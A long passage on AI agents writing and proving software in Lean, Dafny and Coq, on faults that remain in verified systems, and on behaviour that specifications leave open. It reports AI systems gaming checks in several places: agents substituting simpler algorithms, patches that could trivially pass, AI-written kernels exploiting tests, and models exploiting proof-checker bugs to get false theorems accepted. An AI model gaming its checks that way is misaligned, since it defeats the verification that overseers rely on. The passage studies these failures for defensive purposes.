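The tasks were small, most with solutions of under 100 lines, and some were easier than they should have been. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations from another language. These proofs were valid, but they didn't prove what the original task called for.

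Models were already improving quickly. On an older set of Dafny programs, where the model only had to supply the proof, the best success rate was 68% in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 had reached 89% by September 2025. Bursuc and colleagues highlight a rise to 96%, but that figure includes every program that at least one of the models proved, so 89% is the fairer comparison.

Work in 2026 moved on to harder and larger tasks. *AlgoVeri* (2026) gave models matching specifications of classical algorithms in all three languages. Dafny was still the easiest, so the ranking in the table doesn't come only from differences between tasks. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, could write complete proofs in Coq, a proof language now called Rocq, and did better than systems designed for the job.

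*Vero* (2026) asked agents to write whole collections of code, instead of single functions, and prove them correct. Some agents avoided algorithms that were hard to verify and wrote simpler ones that met the same specifications. The proposal to leave code unread allows this substitution, but the simpler program could be much slower if the specification doesn't limit running time.

Langley's experiment in July 2026 shows what this means for one programmer working alone. He wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a widely used compression format. Part of it builds a table, which the decompressor uses to turn bits back into symbols such as letters. The official description of the format contains three sample tables, and Langley used them as example tests. He then stated four properties that every table must have:

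1. The table has the right number of entries.
2. Each symbol has the right number of entries for how often it is expected to occur.
3. Every entry leads only to entries that exist in the table.
4. For any symbol in use and any entry, exactly one of that symbol's entries can lead to it.

Fast decompressors depend on facts like these, but in most languages programmers can only write them down as comments and hope they stay true. Several language models could prove all four in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the allowance on a $20-a-month subscription, though they had to change some of Langley's code to make the proof manageable. His decompressor is also ten times slower than the standard one, and he cautions that the effort of proof may scale badly to larger systems. He and several models also tried to prove that fast machine code matched its Lean counterpart, but they succeeded only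 with tiny functions.

Specialists have used AI to write long proofs about software. Claude took four days to write the compiler proof in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, which is about 7,800 lines long. A comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to its machine instructions.

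The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, 6,657 lines of C and assembly code that Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified in 102 days. If both had worked on it full time, that would be 204 person-days, or about one person-year, compared with twenty for seL4. The proof is much longer, though. It has 1.6 million lines, or about 240 per line of code, which is ten times seL4's ratio. A proof that long would once have been impractical, but agents wrote this one and nobody had to inspect it.

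Their final theorem describes what a user sees. If someone types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted errors. The theorem covers the kernel, the command shell and the echo program together, and it holds even if the power fails. However, like Hoare's proof about division, it doesn't guarantee that an answer ever appears. It also doesn't show that one program can't leak data to another. The theorems for seL4 and xv6 differ, so the comparison of the effort they took is only approximate.

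The agents also needed a lot of expert help. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote instructions about three times as long as their paper. Left alone, the agents described the file system in terms of disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the work stalled. Progress resumed once the researchers made the agents reason about files and directories. Sometimes an agent spent days adding intermediate results without getting closer to a proof. The researchers then threw its work away and started again with a more precise goal.

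On the other hand, agents were good at maintaining proofs. Any change to the xv6 source can alter the whole compiled program and break proofs throughout the project, but an agent repaired them within several hours each time. This makes Langley's worry about badly organised proofs less serious.

A still larger project turned tests into proofs. *Fuzzing* tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source software. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem took 239 of OSS-Fuzz's test programs, which exercise 123 widely shared libraries. For each program, they generated a theorem that it finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude then wrote the proofs.

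Claude's proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Some of them appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random tests are unlikely to find.

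When Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version instead. This made cheating possible, because a program that does nothing never crashes. As Lim and colleagues explain, the system therefore penalised patches and gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected. It also kept a record of every patch for auditing.

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, object that these theorems cover too little, because a fuzz test usually calls a library in one fixed way. Their example is a small library that opens a block of data, reads from it in pieces and closes it. The test reads only once, so a proof can show that it never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes even though the library has a serious bug. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte block and then asks for another 40, the library copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of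 the block.

Their remedy is a test program that can make any sequence of calls the library permits, depending on its input, so a proof about the test covers every program that uses the library correctly. They have published such tests for 29 libraries as a challenge to others. These tests are harder to prove because the proof has to cover call sequences of every length, just as the proof of the duplicates function had to cover lists of every length.

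## Where do faults turn up in programs that have been proved correct?

A fault in a verified program can be in the proved code, in unproved code that runs beside it, in the specification, or in the trusted base. Where most faults occur determines whether reviewers must keep reading the proved code or should spend their time on the other three.

### A compiler and three distributed systems

CompCert is a C compiler, and most of it comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program should. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, each with only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

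"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which more than 325 bugs were reported to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert also had faults, but they were in particular places. One test program checked whether −1 is at most `(1 && x)`, which equals either 0 or 1. This is always true, but the code CompCert produced evaluated it as false because CompCert treated the comparison as one between unsigned numbers. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which first interprets the source code and was not covered by the proof.

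Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, on which its proof relied. The description omitted the fact that a certain instruction has room for only a 16-bit number. CompCert therefore produced an instruction containing −44,432, although a signed 16-bit number can't go below −32,768. The next tool rejected the instruction, so no faulty program was produced.

Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle section, which rewrites programs to make them faster, though they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly because of their bug reports. Yang's team used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no wrong-code bugs.

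*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or machines fail. The rules they follow, called a protocol, are notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs and found none, whereas users and developers of four unverified systems had reported 12 in a single year.

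They found 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the shim layer, the mostly unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but also allowed them inside a command's arguments, so a client could hide a second command in the first. It also erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang.

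One of the 11 is a borderline case. Verdi's developers had proved a short function that lists the entries another server has missed. The function calls itself once per entry, and when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, it ran out of memory for these calls and crashed. The proof did not cover memory use. An experienced programmer who read the function might well have spotted the problem, so this case supports reading proved code.

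Two of the remaining bugs were in specifications. A network sometimes delivers the same request twice. The server should carry it out only once; otherwise, a counter that a user increased by one will go up by two. IronFleet's servers ignored duplicates, but their specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug, and they added a comment to the code to make the omission clear. The other faulty specification was an assertion in a Chapar example that could never fail.

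The last three bugs were in the verification tools. The script that built IronFleet read the verifier's error count but not the message after it, which reported that the prover had crashed. When the prover crashed, every program passed, even one that asserted something false. The prover in IronFleet's download did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries. On Linux and macOS, interrupting the verifier partway through produced a message that the files had passed.

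Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the few hundred lines where proved and unproved code meet, and their testing toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They also wrote a tool that looks for gaps in a specification by disabling random parts of the program and running the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification may not require the disabled part. The tool needed an average of 18 attempts in one function and 8,015 in another to find IronFleet's missing rule about duplicates.

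### The attack on lean-zip

Both of these studies tested code that people had written and proved. The Lean version of the zlib compression library that De Moura described, called lean-zip, is the work of AI agents. According to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, ran the experiment with Claude. The AI first wrote a readable Lean version and ran zlib's existing tests on it. It then proved several theorems, of which the most important is:

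decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

This holds at every compression level for data smaller than one gigabyte. The compression format has no such limit, but the AI needed some bound to finish its proof and chose one that was large enough. In a later version of the theorem, which Lean's developers presented in June 2026, the caller sets the limit.

Two functions that each return their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, although they would fail zlib's tests. The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, but an attacker would send a file made some other way.

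Kiran Gopinathan describes running such an attack in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, because Claude might give up early if it learned that the code was verified, and then told Claude to look for bugs. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, which ran for about 19 hours and tried 105,823,818 inputs. It also wrote 48 files by hand modelled on known attacks against zlib, and used tools that detect misuse of memory.

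None of this turned up a memory error in lean-zip's own code, but it did turn up two other faults. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either one.

The AI agents had proved nothing about the part of lean-zip that reads archives, and it contained a fault. A ZIP file records how much compressed data it contains, and the archive reader requested that much memory without first checking the figure against the size of the file. A tiny file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program. The standard program unzip makes this check.

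The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. The largest number it can represent is 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the stated size of a file's contents is that many bytes, adding 24 makes the total wrap around to 23, the way a car's mileage counter returns to zero after its maximum. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but may copy far more into them, overwriting whatever is stored next to them. Attackers can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program.

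When Gopinathan published the result, the overflow affected every version of Lean 4 and a proposed fix was awaiting approval. The overflow is in the runtime, which belongs to the trusted base because every proof about a compiled Lean program assumes it works. An archive reader that checked the claimed size would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip.

The result supports the theorem less strongly than the number of runs suggests, because the tools were looking for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in code without theorems. Claude, which wrote its assessment without knowing that the code was verified, gave much of the credit to the language's type system. The attack therefore shows that lean-zip is hard to break into, but it is only weak evidence that the program always returns the right data.

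### Faults in the checker

Lean's proof checker is a program called the *kernel*. De Moura argues that it can be trusted because, at a few thousand lines, it is short enough to audit completely, and because other people can write independent versions to compare with it. Both reasons were put to a hard test in the summer of 2026.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The official kernel accepted the disproof, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug.

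The bug was in how the kernel checked definitions of new types. When one type contains another in a certain way, the kernel builds a simplified copy of the definition and checks that instead. The copy left out any part of the original that none of the type's fields used, so the kernel never checked that part. Someone could put nonsense there, such as an instruction to read a field from the wrong kind of record, and use the resulting type to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

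Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the forum Tildes. The developers released a corrected version the same day.

Listing a theorem's axioms would not have exposed this bug, since the false proof needed no extra ones. An up-to-date independent checker would have been a better safeguard. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because an unrelated bug made that version accept the kind of nonsense the disproof contained. Nanoda's developer had already fixed that bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official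 kernel because its author had adapted that part from the kernel.

The exploit is now a standing test for Lean checkers. In Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of 19 programs reject it. The only two that accept it are an old official kernel and a program that reads the file without checking the proof.

A week before Kumar's bug was fixed, Lean (2026) released a fix for another, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's release notes of 10 August list five confirmed bugs that could let the kernel accept false theorems, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Two of the five could also make Comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources, accept false theorems unless the user ran an independent checker as well.

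OpenAI's unreleased models found another kernel bug. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found to be equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal, even when comparing them directly would have failed. An OpenAI agent wrote two false proofs that exploited this. Nanoda rejected both, according to Lean's notes of 21 August. But it accepted a false proof based on a different bug, which Lean's developers believe lean4lean does not have.

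The same release fixed faults beneath the kernel. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, someone could overflow one of the runtime's counters and use the resulting memory corruption to prove a contradiction. The kernel also relied on a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and older versions of that library had bugs that could produce wrong results. The kernel's trusted base was therefore much larger than a few thousand lines.

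These bugs mostly needed specially constructed input, so they are unlikely to make the checker accept an honest mistake. In ordinary use, for example, another part of Lean would have caught the nonsense in the Collatz disproof before it reached the kernel. The bugs matter more when an AI writes the proofs, because a model that makes millions of attempts and succeeds whenever the checker accepts one may find a bug instead of a valid proof.

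In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, unrelated to Anthropic's genuine one. The company's write-up, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, explains that its researchers were using GPT-5.6 to review Lean's code when they found that one text function could give two different answers.

Lean can work out the value of an expression either from its logical definition or by running compiled code, which is faster. The researchers asked for one byte of the text "a truly marvelous proof", at a position astronomically far beyond its end. The logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole phrase. Lean accepted both as values of the same expression, so it could prove that an empty text equalled a non-empty one. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction.

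The kernel worked correctly here. A proof that uses compiled code adds an axiom stating that the compiler can be trusted, and in this case it couldn't be. The command `#print axioms` lists this axiom after the three that ordinary Lean proofs use, so a reader can see that the proof relies on the compiler. A developer proposed a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the team adopted it about three hours after the report. Another developer removed the remaining mismatch between the logic and the compiled code within five days.

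Anyone checking a proof from an untrusted source therefore needs both an axiom listing and an independent checker, because they catch different faults. The listing would have exposed the Fermat proof but not the Collatz proof, which a current version of the checker nanoda would have rejected.

### Where the proof stops

The most public argument about this has been over verified cryptographic libraries. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two of them, libcrux and hpke-rs, nine of which were in code without proofs. In one, different versions of the code ordered a number's bytes differently, so messages failed to decrypt in the encryption that Signal uses to protect against quantum computers. Another could make a program reuse a number that it must use only once.

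Kobeissi uses the term *verification boundary* for the line between proved code and code that users have to trust, and argues that unclear communication about it gives people false assurance. *The Verification Facade* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, later reported a total of 16 vulnerabilities across six projects by the same developer. They include wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms (ones that can lead to false conclusions), as well as bugs in the unproved code around the verified parts.

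Translation between languages can also introduce faults. These libraries are written in Rust, but their proofs are about a translation into another language, F*, that a tool called Hax produces in 35 phases. In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi identifies places where the two versions can differ in meaning. If they do, what was proved about the F* version may not hold for the Rust code that people run.

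A specification can be wrong even when every proof is valid. *The Prover Is the Judge* gives an example from security software that AI agents wrote and proved. An encryption method called FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the number of bits it packs into each value depends on the size. The agents specified two bits for every size, which is right only for the smallest, and then proved that the code matched this specification. The code passed the published test cases for the smallest size, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

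The table below sorts the faults described so far, except those in Lean's kernel and compiler. It also leaves out a few CompCert crashes that Yang and colleagues did not locate, and the vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries for which there is no exact count by place.

| Place | Faults |
|---|---|
| Proved code | None that broke a proved property in CompCert, the three distributed systems or lean-zip |
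| Unproved code beside it | 6 in CompCert, 11 in the distributed systems, 1 in lean-zip, 9 in libcrux and hpke-rs |
| Specification | 2 in the distributed systems, 1 in FrodoKEM |
| Trusted base | 2 in CompCert, 3 in the distributed systems' tools, 1 in Lean's runtime |

This is good evidence for leaving proved code unread, provided someone examines everything around it. However, the sample is small, and the researchers chose which systems to attack. A proved property can also be narrow. Verdi's function had a proof but still ran out of memory, and a proof of correct output does not rule out timing leaks.

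Working on a proof can expose bugs before the proof is complete. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a bug that researchers found while verifying SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The bug was in a routine that writes its output in three steps. The second step could start again at the beginning of the output and overwrite what the first had written. This did no harm when a program requested all the output at once, but two new encryption standards request it in pieces. SymCrypt's developers found the same bug independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations.

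People need to know what a proof doesn't cover to decide what they still have to read or test. Regehr (2026), one of the researchers who tested CompCert, wrote that the core problem with formal verification is "figuring out what was proved" and whether it is relevant to what people care about. The limits of a proof therefore have to be as easy to read as the specification. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, whose company Cryspen makes libcrux, replied to the criticism in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He maintained that Cryspen had always told its users what it verified and what it assumed, but the company also began rewriting its documentation to make this clearer.

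A clear statement of lean-zip's guarantee would have taken only a few lines: decompression recovers any data under one gigabyte that lean-zip has compressed, no theorem covers the archive reader, and the guarantee depends on Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime. Someone who read those lines before opening a stranger's ZIP file would have known to test the archive reader first.

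## What can a component do that its specification never mentions?

Even a component with a valid proof and a sound trusted base can do things that its specification doesn't cover. Take a function that sorts staff records for a company directory. Its specification requires the result to contain the same records as the input, in alphabetical order of department. Its precondition is that every record names a department. That leaves a lot open:

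| Kind of unspecified behaviour | What the sorting function may still do |
|---|---|
| Time, memory and energy | Take a day, fill the computer's memory or drain its battery |
| Choice among permitted results | List the people within a department in any order |
| Side effects | Rearrange the caller's own copy of the list, or save it to a file |
| Response to a broken precondition | Crash, or silently drop a record that has no department |
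| Extra functions | Email the list to someone |

A component's running time can reveal a secret. Suppose a function checks an eight-letter password, and its specification requires it to return "true" exactly when the guess is right. The obvious program compares the letters from left to right and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is correct. Someone who can measure the difference can find the password one letter at a time. With lower-case letters this takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion. A program that always compares all eight letters satisfies the same specification without this leak.

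Broken preconditions can be just as harmful. In C++, a programmer can give the standard sorting function, `std::sort`, a rule for deciding which of two items comes first. The rule must never put either of two equal items before the other. A programmer who writes "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" breaks this precondition. The C++ standard then doesn't define what the function does, and some versions read memory outside the list. In Meyer's terms, the bug is the caller's, but the program may still crash.

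Log4j, a Java library for recording what a program does, had a feature that most of its users didn't need. If a message it recorded contained a certain kind of text, the library contacted another computer to look something up. In December 2021 users learned that attackers could exploit this feature to run their own code on other people's servers. As *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* warns, code review can't reliably find deliberately hidden vulnerabilities, and a specification exposes them only if they break one of its requirements.

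### How the order of a list can reveal a secret

Suppose each staff record holds a department, a salary and a name, and the company deletes the salaries after sorting and before publishing the directory. Three people work in Sales:

```python
staff = [("Sales", 52000, "Ann"),
         ("Sales", 47000, "Ben"),
         ("Sales", 61000, "Cat")]

sorted(staff)                                # Ben, Ann, Cat
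sorted(staff, key=lambda person: person[0])  # Ann, Ben, Cat
```

The first call to `sorted` compares whole records, so it orders people in the same department by salary. The published list puts Ben, who earns the least, first and Cat, who earns the most, last. The second call compares only departments, and Python leaves tied records in their original order. Both results satisfy the specification. The leak could be unintentional, because `sorted(staff)` is shorter and more obvious to write.

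Three tied records have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 permitted orders. Twenty have 20! (20 × 19 × … × 1), or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Since log₂(20!) is about 61, the order of 20 tied records can carry 61 bits of information, enough to answer 61 yes-or-no questions or encode any 18-digit number.

A sort that keeps tied records in their original order is called *stable*. If the specification requires a stable sort, each input has exactly one permitted result, so the 61 bits drop to zero. The salaries can then affect the published order only if they already affected the input order.

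An implementation that satisfies its specification but reveals a secret through the choices left to it is an instance of the *refinement paradox*, which Jeremy Jacob described in the late 1980s. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a very small example. A system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the list of possible outputs reveals nothing. But a programmer may implement this system with one that always outputs the secret:

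| Secret | Output | Original system | System that always outputs the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Possible | Possible |
| 0 | 1 | Possible | Impossible |
| 1 | 0 | Possible | Impossible |
| 1 | 1 | Possible | Possible |

The new system never does anything that the original could not do. Nothing looks wrong in a single run where the secret and the output are both 1. The leak appears only in comparison with a run where the secret is 0. Secrecy is therefore a property of a set of runs, and Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of property a *hyperproperty*.

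Other rules, such as "the program never writes to the network after reading a file", apply to each run separately. Refinement only removes runs, so if every run of the original system obeys such a rule, every run of the refined system does too. A secrecy rule can fail after refinement because the removed runs may be the ones that prevented an observer from working out the secret.

Even the original system is less secure than it looks. If it picks each of its three options with equal probability, its output matches the secret two-thirds of the time. The policy it satisfies covers only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are.

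### Defining and proving secrecy

The standard definition of secrecy is *noninterference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. It requires that users with access to secrets have no effect on what users with access only to public information see. For every run of the system, there must be another run without any of the secret users' commands in which the public users see exactly the same things.

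This definition applies to systems that make no free choices. For other systems, Clarkson and Schneider describe a generalised version, which requires that for any two runs, there is a run with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. In the table above, the runs "secret 0, output 0" and "secret 1, output 1" require a run "secret 0, output 1". The original system has that run, but the system that always outputs the secret doesn't.

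A stricter condition, *observational determinism*, requires that any two runs that look the same to the public at the start continue to look the same. It survives refinement, because removing runs can't create a pair that violates it. However, it rules out the original system in the table and many harmless choices, such as which of two waiting programs to run first.

One way to prove this kind of property is to compare two copies of a program. For the staff directory, the copies receive lists that differ only in salaries, and the proof must show that they publish the same names in the same order. The stable sort passes, but `sorted(staff)` fails because swapping Ann's and Ben's salaries also swaps their names in the output. Clarkson and Schneider show that this method turns many secrecy properties into ordinary properties of the combined program, which existing ways of proving programs correct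 can handle.

Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* instead changes the definition of refinement so that an implementation may reveal no more than its specification does. The method tracks which values the secret could still have, given everything an observer has seen. Suppose the secret is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Publishing whether the secret is odd or even leaves two possible values, and publishing the secret itself leaves one. A specification that lets the program publish any number from 0 to 3 leaves all four possible, so Morgan's definition rules out an implementation that publishes the secret. Overwriting the published number afterwards doesn't help, because the observer has already seen it.

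A definition could keep secrets by allowing no implementations at all, so Morgan shows that this one permits useful programs by using it to derive a known protocol that lets a group of diners learn whether one of them paid the bill without learning who. The person writing the specification has to mark which information is secret. If the directory's author never marks the salaries as secret, the definition can't protect them.

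### When users rely on what nobody promised

Choices that a specification leaves open also cause trouble when there is no secret to protect. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* describes the Google engineer Hyrum Wright's observation that once enough people use a system, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", regardless of the promises in its contract.

The specification of `std::sort` doesn't promise to keep ties in their original order, but common versions of the function did so on short lists. According to *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022), they sorted short lists with insertion sort, which keeps ties in order. One version used it for up to about 16 items and another for up to 30, depending on the type of data. *For what inputs is std::sort unstable?* (2020) gives a 17-item list on which the first version reordered ties and a 31-item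 list on which both did. A programmer who tried only ten-item lists would have seen ties stay in order every time and could easily have come to rely on it.

Google's engineers ran into such assumptions when they wanted to replace the sorting method with a faster one. Many teams had *golden tests*, which compare a program's output with a saved copy. These tests failed when tied items came out in a different order, but the failures didn't show whether anyone needed the old order. The engineers concluded that the repairs were almost impossible to automate.

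Databases can differ in the same way. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* gives an example in which five rows tie on the column used for sorting. Their values in the other column were entered in the order 3, 2, 3, 2, 3. MySQL kept that order, while PostgreSQL returned 3, 3, 2, 2, 3. Both results were correct, but a program written for one database might fail with the other.

Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Assumptions on Deterministic Implementations of Non-deterministic Specifications*, measured how often tests rely on behavior that a specification doesn't guarantee. They found 31 methods in Java's standard library whose specifications allow more than one result. For example, a method that lists the members of a set may return them in any order. Their tool, NonDex, makes these methods return different permitted results. If a test normally passes but fails under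 NonDex, it probably depends on a result that the specification doesn't guarantee.

NonDex found 60 such tests in 21 of 195 open-source projects (11%) and 110 in 34 of 72 student submissions for a programming assignment (47%).

The problem remained in 2025, when Ke and Marinov ran an updated version of the tool on newer projects for *Evaluating NONDEX for Modern Java Ecosystem*. They confirmed 734 such tests in 31 of 125 projects built with Maven, and 267 in 25 of 121 built with Gradle. The shares of projects affected, 25% and 21%, are about twice the 2016 figure. But Ke and Marinov chose popular, large projects, which have more places for a mistake to occur, and one project contained 361 of the 734 tests.

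One wrong assumption can also affect many projects. Gradle checked that a list of excluded files had not changed by comparing two copies item by item. Both copies came from a set, which Java may list in any order, so the check could fail even when the files were the same. In a separate group of 69 smaller projects, this mistake caused 109 of the 626 unreliable tests that Ke and Marinov examined. The owners of those projects could not fix it in their own code. Ke and Marinov corrected Gradle itself, and its developers accepted the change.

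These findings weaken Hoare's conclusion that a programmer may always replace one subroutine with another that meets the same criterion. The replacement is safe only if callers rely on nothing beyond the specification. Kindel's practice of deleting the code and having an AI rewrite it tests this assumption each time.

### Behaviour beneath the interface

A component may also rely on physical effects that its designers' usual description leaves out. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that a computer designed by trial and error. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using at most 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip.

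The task was difficult because the circuit had no clock. Each cell reacted within 5 billionths of a second, but one cycle of the slower tone lasted a thousandth of a second. The computer began with 50 random designs, loaded each onto a real chip and scored it only on its output. It then combined and altered the better designs to produce the next 50. After about 4,100 rounds, the best circuit cleanly distinguished the two tones. The experiment took two to three weeks.

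Thompson then held cells at a constant value to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding one of them constant still badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A wiring diagram would not have explained how the circuit worked.

The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range of the experiment but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another design in the final group came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more rounds restored perfect performance.

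*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* explains that evolved circuits can use many features of their environment that the experimenter never specified. Scoring only the output makes this more likely, and has also led some AI-written kernels, small programs for graphics chips, to exploit their tests.

Ordinary processors can have the opposite problem, in which physical behaviour that nobody needs reveals information. Researchers announced the best-known case, Spectre, in January 2018. A processor's interface is its instruction set, which defines the result of each instruction but usually not its timing. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, as its interface requires.

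However, some of the data the processor fetched may remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. The processor can read cached data more quickly, so an attacker can work out what it fetched by timing later reads. A program can therefore leak a secret that its own checks would have stopped it from reading openly. Every instruction still gives the correct final result, so a proof that relies only on those results remains valid but doesn't cover the leak.

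### Adding requirements

The most direct response is to put the missing behaviour in the specification. For example, De Moura's constant-time rule for encryption software forbids branches that depend on the secret key and memory access patterns that reveal anything about it. A similar rule for passwords would reject the function that stops at the first wrong letter.

A constant-time rule concerns how a program runs, so it can't be expressed as a condition on the function's result. De Moura therefore wants verification tools to include special languages for reasoning about timing and memory layout. Even a program that obeys the rule on every path it actually takes can leak information through work that the processor starts by mistake and discards. Its power use may also vary with the key even when its running time doesn't.

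A specification can also limit time or memory directly. The C++ standard originally limited `std::sort` to an average of roughly n log n comparisons for a list of n items. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* constructs an awkward comparison rule that made an early version use 10,262,323 comparisons for 6,400 items, where n log₂ n is about 81,000.

Since 2011 the standard has applied the limit to the worst case as well. LLVM's version of the function did not meet this requirement until LLVM 14, released in 2022. It now counts its divisions of the list and, after a fixed number, switches to a method that is never very slow. At Google, only about one call in several thousand reached that point, and the engineers found no significant improvement in speed from the change. Ordinary use had therefore given little sign that the function was breaking its specification, although an attacker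 could have supplied a list that made it very slow.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a stronger kind of limit, a reliable upper bound on the seL4 kernel's running time, calculated from its machine code. The bound depends on the processor, so a new processor may need a new analysis. A limit on memory would have ruled out the crash in lean-zip's archive reader. But someone has to think of each limit before adding it, so a list of requirements can't cover effects that nobody has discovered.

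### Forbidding behaviour by default

Containment avoids some of this difficulty by forbidding everything except what a component needs. One method is to use *effect types*, which show what a function may do besides returning a result. In Haskell, a function typed as taking one list of integers and returning another normally can't write to a file or use the network. A reader can learn this from the type without opening the code.

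Tracking effects in types makes extra work for programmers. If a function deep inside a program starts writing to a file, its type has to change, and usually the types of the functions that call it have to change too. Haskell also has ways around the restriction, so a tool must check that the code doesn't use them. Ordinary effect types don't limit how much time or memory a function uses.

A *sandbox* restricts what a program can do while it runs, whatever language the program is written in. A sandbox that let a server connect only to a short list of approved computers would have blocked the usual attacks on Log4j. But someone has to write and update that list, and the list is less useful for a component that has to connect to unfamiliar computers, such as a web browser.

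Strict rules also stop harmless programs. Clarkson and Schneider's rule forbids a program from writing to the network after it reads a file. A sandbox could enforce this by halting the program at the first forbidden write. That would also halt a program that reads its settings from a file and then downloads an update, because downloading requires sending a request.

The seL4 kernel combines narrow permissions with proof. Programs that run on it can act only through *capabilities*, permissions that the kernel stores and no program can forge. A start-up program divides the system into partitions, gives each one the capabilities it needs and then destroys itself. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* that a form of noninterference holds for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. They assumed that all the programs running on it were malicious and working together.

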